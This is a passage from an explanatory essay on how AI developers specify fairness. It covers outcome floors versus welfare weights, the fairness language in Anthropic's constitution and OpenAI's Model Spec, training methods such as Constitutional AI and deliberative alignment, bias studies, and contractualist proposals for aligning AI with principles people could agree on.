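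A floor on results and a welfare function are also more alike than they seem. A floor does not stop the developer from using all the available information to estimate rewards. Once training has found the penalty rate just high enough to maintain the floor, that rate is a weight on B's interests. In practice, a developer using a welfare function fixes the weight in advance and accepts whatever division results, while one using a floor fixes the minimum and lets the weight adjust.

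### What developers write down

A floor requires a countable quantity, such as hours or loans. A chatbot that comments on essays or advises a landlord about tenants rarely has such a quantity to work with, so developers describe fair behaviour in words.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists fairness, justice and equality among many unranked values that Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. Anthropic compares Claude's role in political matters to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, and wants people across the political spectrum to be able to see Claude as fair. Claude should also not help businesses discriminate illegally against their own users, a rule that businesses using Claude cannot override. For harder cases, Anthropic suggests ideals such as the golden rule and the veil of ignorance.

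In its Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, OpenAI says it wants its models to treat similar people and groups similarly unless the context provides a legitimate reason not to. The models should also apply the same standards whatever a person's demographic group or ideology.

Both documents are mostly about equal treatment. Neither contains a formula for dividing goods, so a developer could not use either one to decide whether to give A 8 hours and B 4, or A 3 and B 9.

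### From text to behaviour

Developers usually teach a model written rules through training that closely resembles RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's original method. A language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written principle, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. The model then uses a principle to choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on these choices instead of human comparisons of harmfulness. This turns the rule into a set of preferences, with a language model as the rater. Anthropic says that Claude now uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

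Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced a related method, deliberative alignment, for models that reason before they answer. OpenAI trains the model on examples in which it recalls the relevant part of a written safety policy and applies it. A second model that can read the policy then scores further answers. The researchers tested the method on safety policies, not on rules about fairness.

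Some evidence suggests that changing a model's written rules changes its behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on a constitution written by Anthropic. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and one of its principles favoured answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it relied less on stereotypes than the other model in all nine social categories of a standard test, and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The stereotype test covers assumptions about people, such as whether a model guesses that the older of two people is forgetful, but not how a model divides things between people.

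A rule can also work without training when it is added to the prompt. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2 for yes-or-no decisions in 70 situations, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, sex and race. The model tended to favour women and people who were not white, and to disfavour older people. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore these characteristics, greatly reduced the differences. Claude 2 is an old model, but the experiment isolates the effect of the added words because nothing else changed.

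Evidence about the current documents is weaker. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models handle paired requests from opposite political sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs, GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Llama 4 in 66 per cent. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models to grade the answers. The scores also predate the 2026 constitution, and they reflect the combined effect of written rules and the rest of each company's training.

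### Agreement instead of aggregation

Contractualists in moral philosophy hold that a rule is justified if everyone it affects could reasonably accept it. Tan and colleagues, who distinguished self-regarding from all-things-considered preferences, favour this approach for AI. They argue that developers should align a system with standards that suit its role and that people with different values could agree on, rather than with the sum of everybody's preferences.

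In the scheduler, the plain sum lets A's gains outweigh B's losses, while a contractualist compares the complaints that each person could make. B could object to getting nothing when a floor would give her 4 hours and still leave A with 8. A could object to maximin, which reduces her benefit from 36 to 9 so that B can gain 9. Both complaints have some force, which favours a division somewhere in between, but they don't determine whether the floor should be 3, 4 or 5 hours.

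The rule people agree on can also depend on what the machine is for. Patients sharing a medical device might agree to give more time to whoever needs it more, while members of a workshop might agree on equal time regardless of how much each person benefits. The learned rewards could be 3 and 1 in both cases, but the appropriate rules would differ, as they do in the needs and tastes versions of the fruit problem.

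In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) argue that following a user's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, gives a system too little guidance when several people have competing claims. They also argue that this approach fails to justify the system's behaviour to people who never chose it. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, so that people who disagree about values can still accept the result. In the navigation example, residents of the quiet street would have a say in the rule even though none of them rated the app.

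One objection is that people still have to use their judgement to choose and interpret the rules. Company staff wrote most of the texts that developers now use. When members of the public wrote one instead, they voted on the principles, so the researchers needed a way to combine their votes. Philosophers who ask what people could reasonably accept have to judge what is reasonable. If labellers' opinions are too biased or too divided to be a source of fairness, it isn't clear why drafters' opinions would be better.

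Contractualists can accept that judgement is unavoidable but argue that some ways of using it are fairer than others. A published rule applies to cases its writers haven't seen, and the people it affects can object to it or compare it with what the system does, which they can't easily do with a reward model. Asking people about rules can also reveal views that don't show up when they judge individual cases, as Bigman and Gray found for driverless cars.

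This reply is stronger for choosing rules than for interpreting them. OpenAI's principle allows different treatment when there is a legitimate reason for it. A gets three times as much out of an hour as B does, and the principle does not specify whether that is a legitimate reason to give her more hours. How a model applies the principle here will depend on what it learned from its training text and from the people and models that rated its answers.
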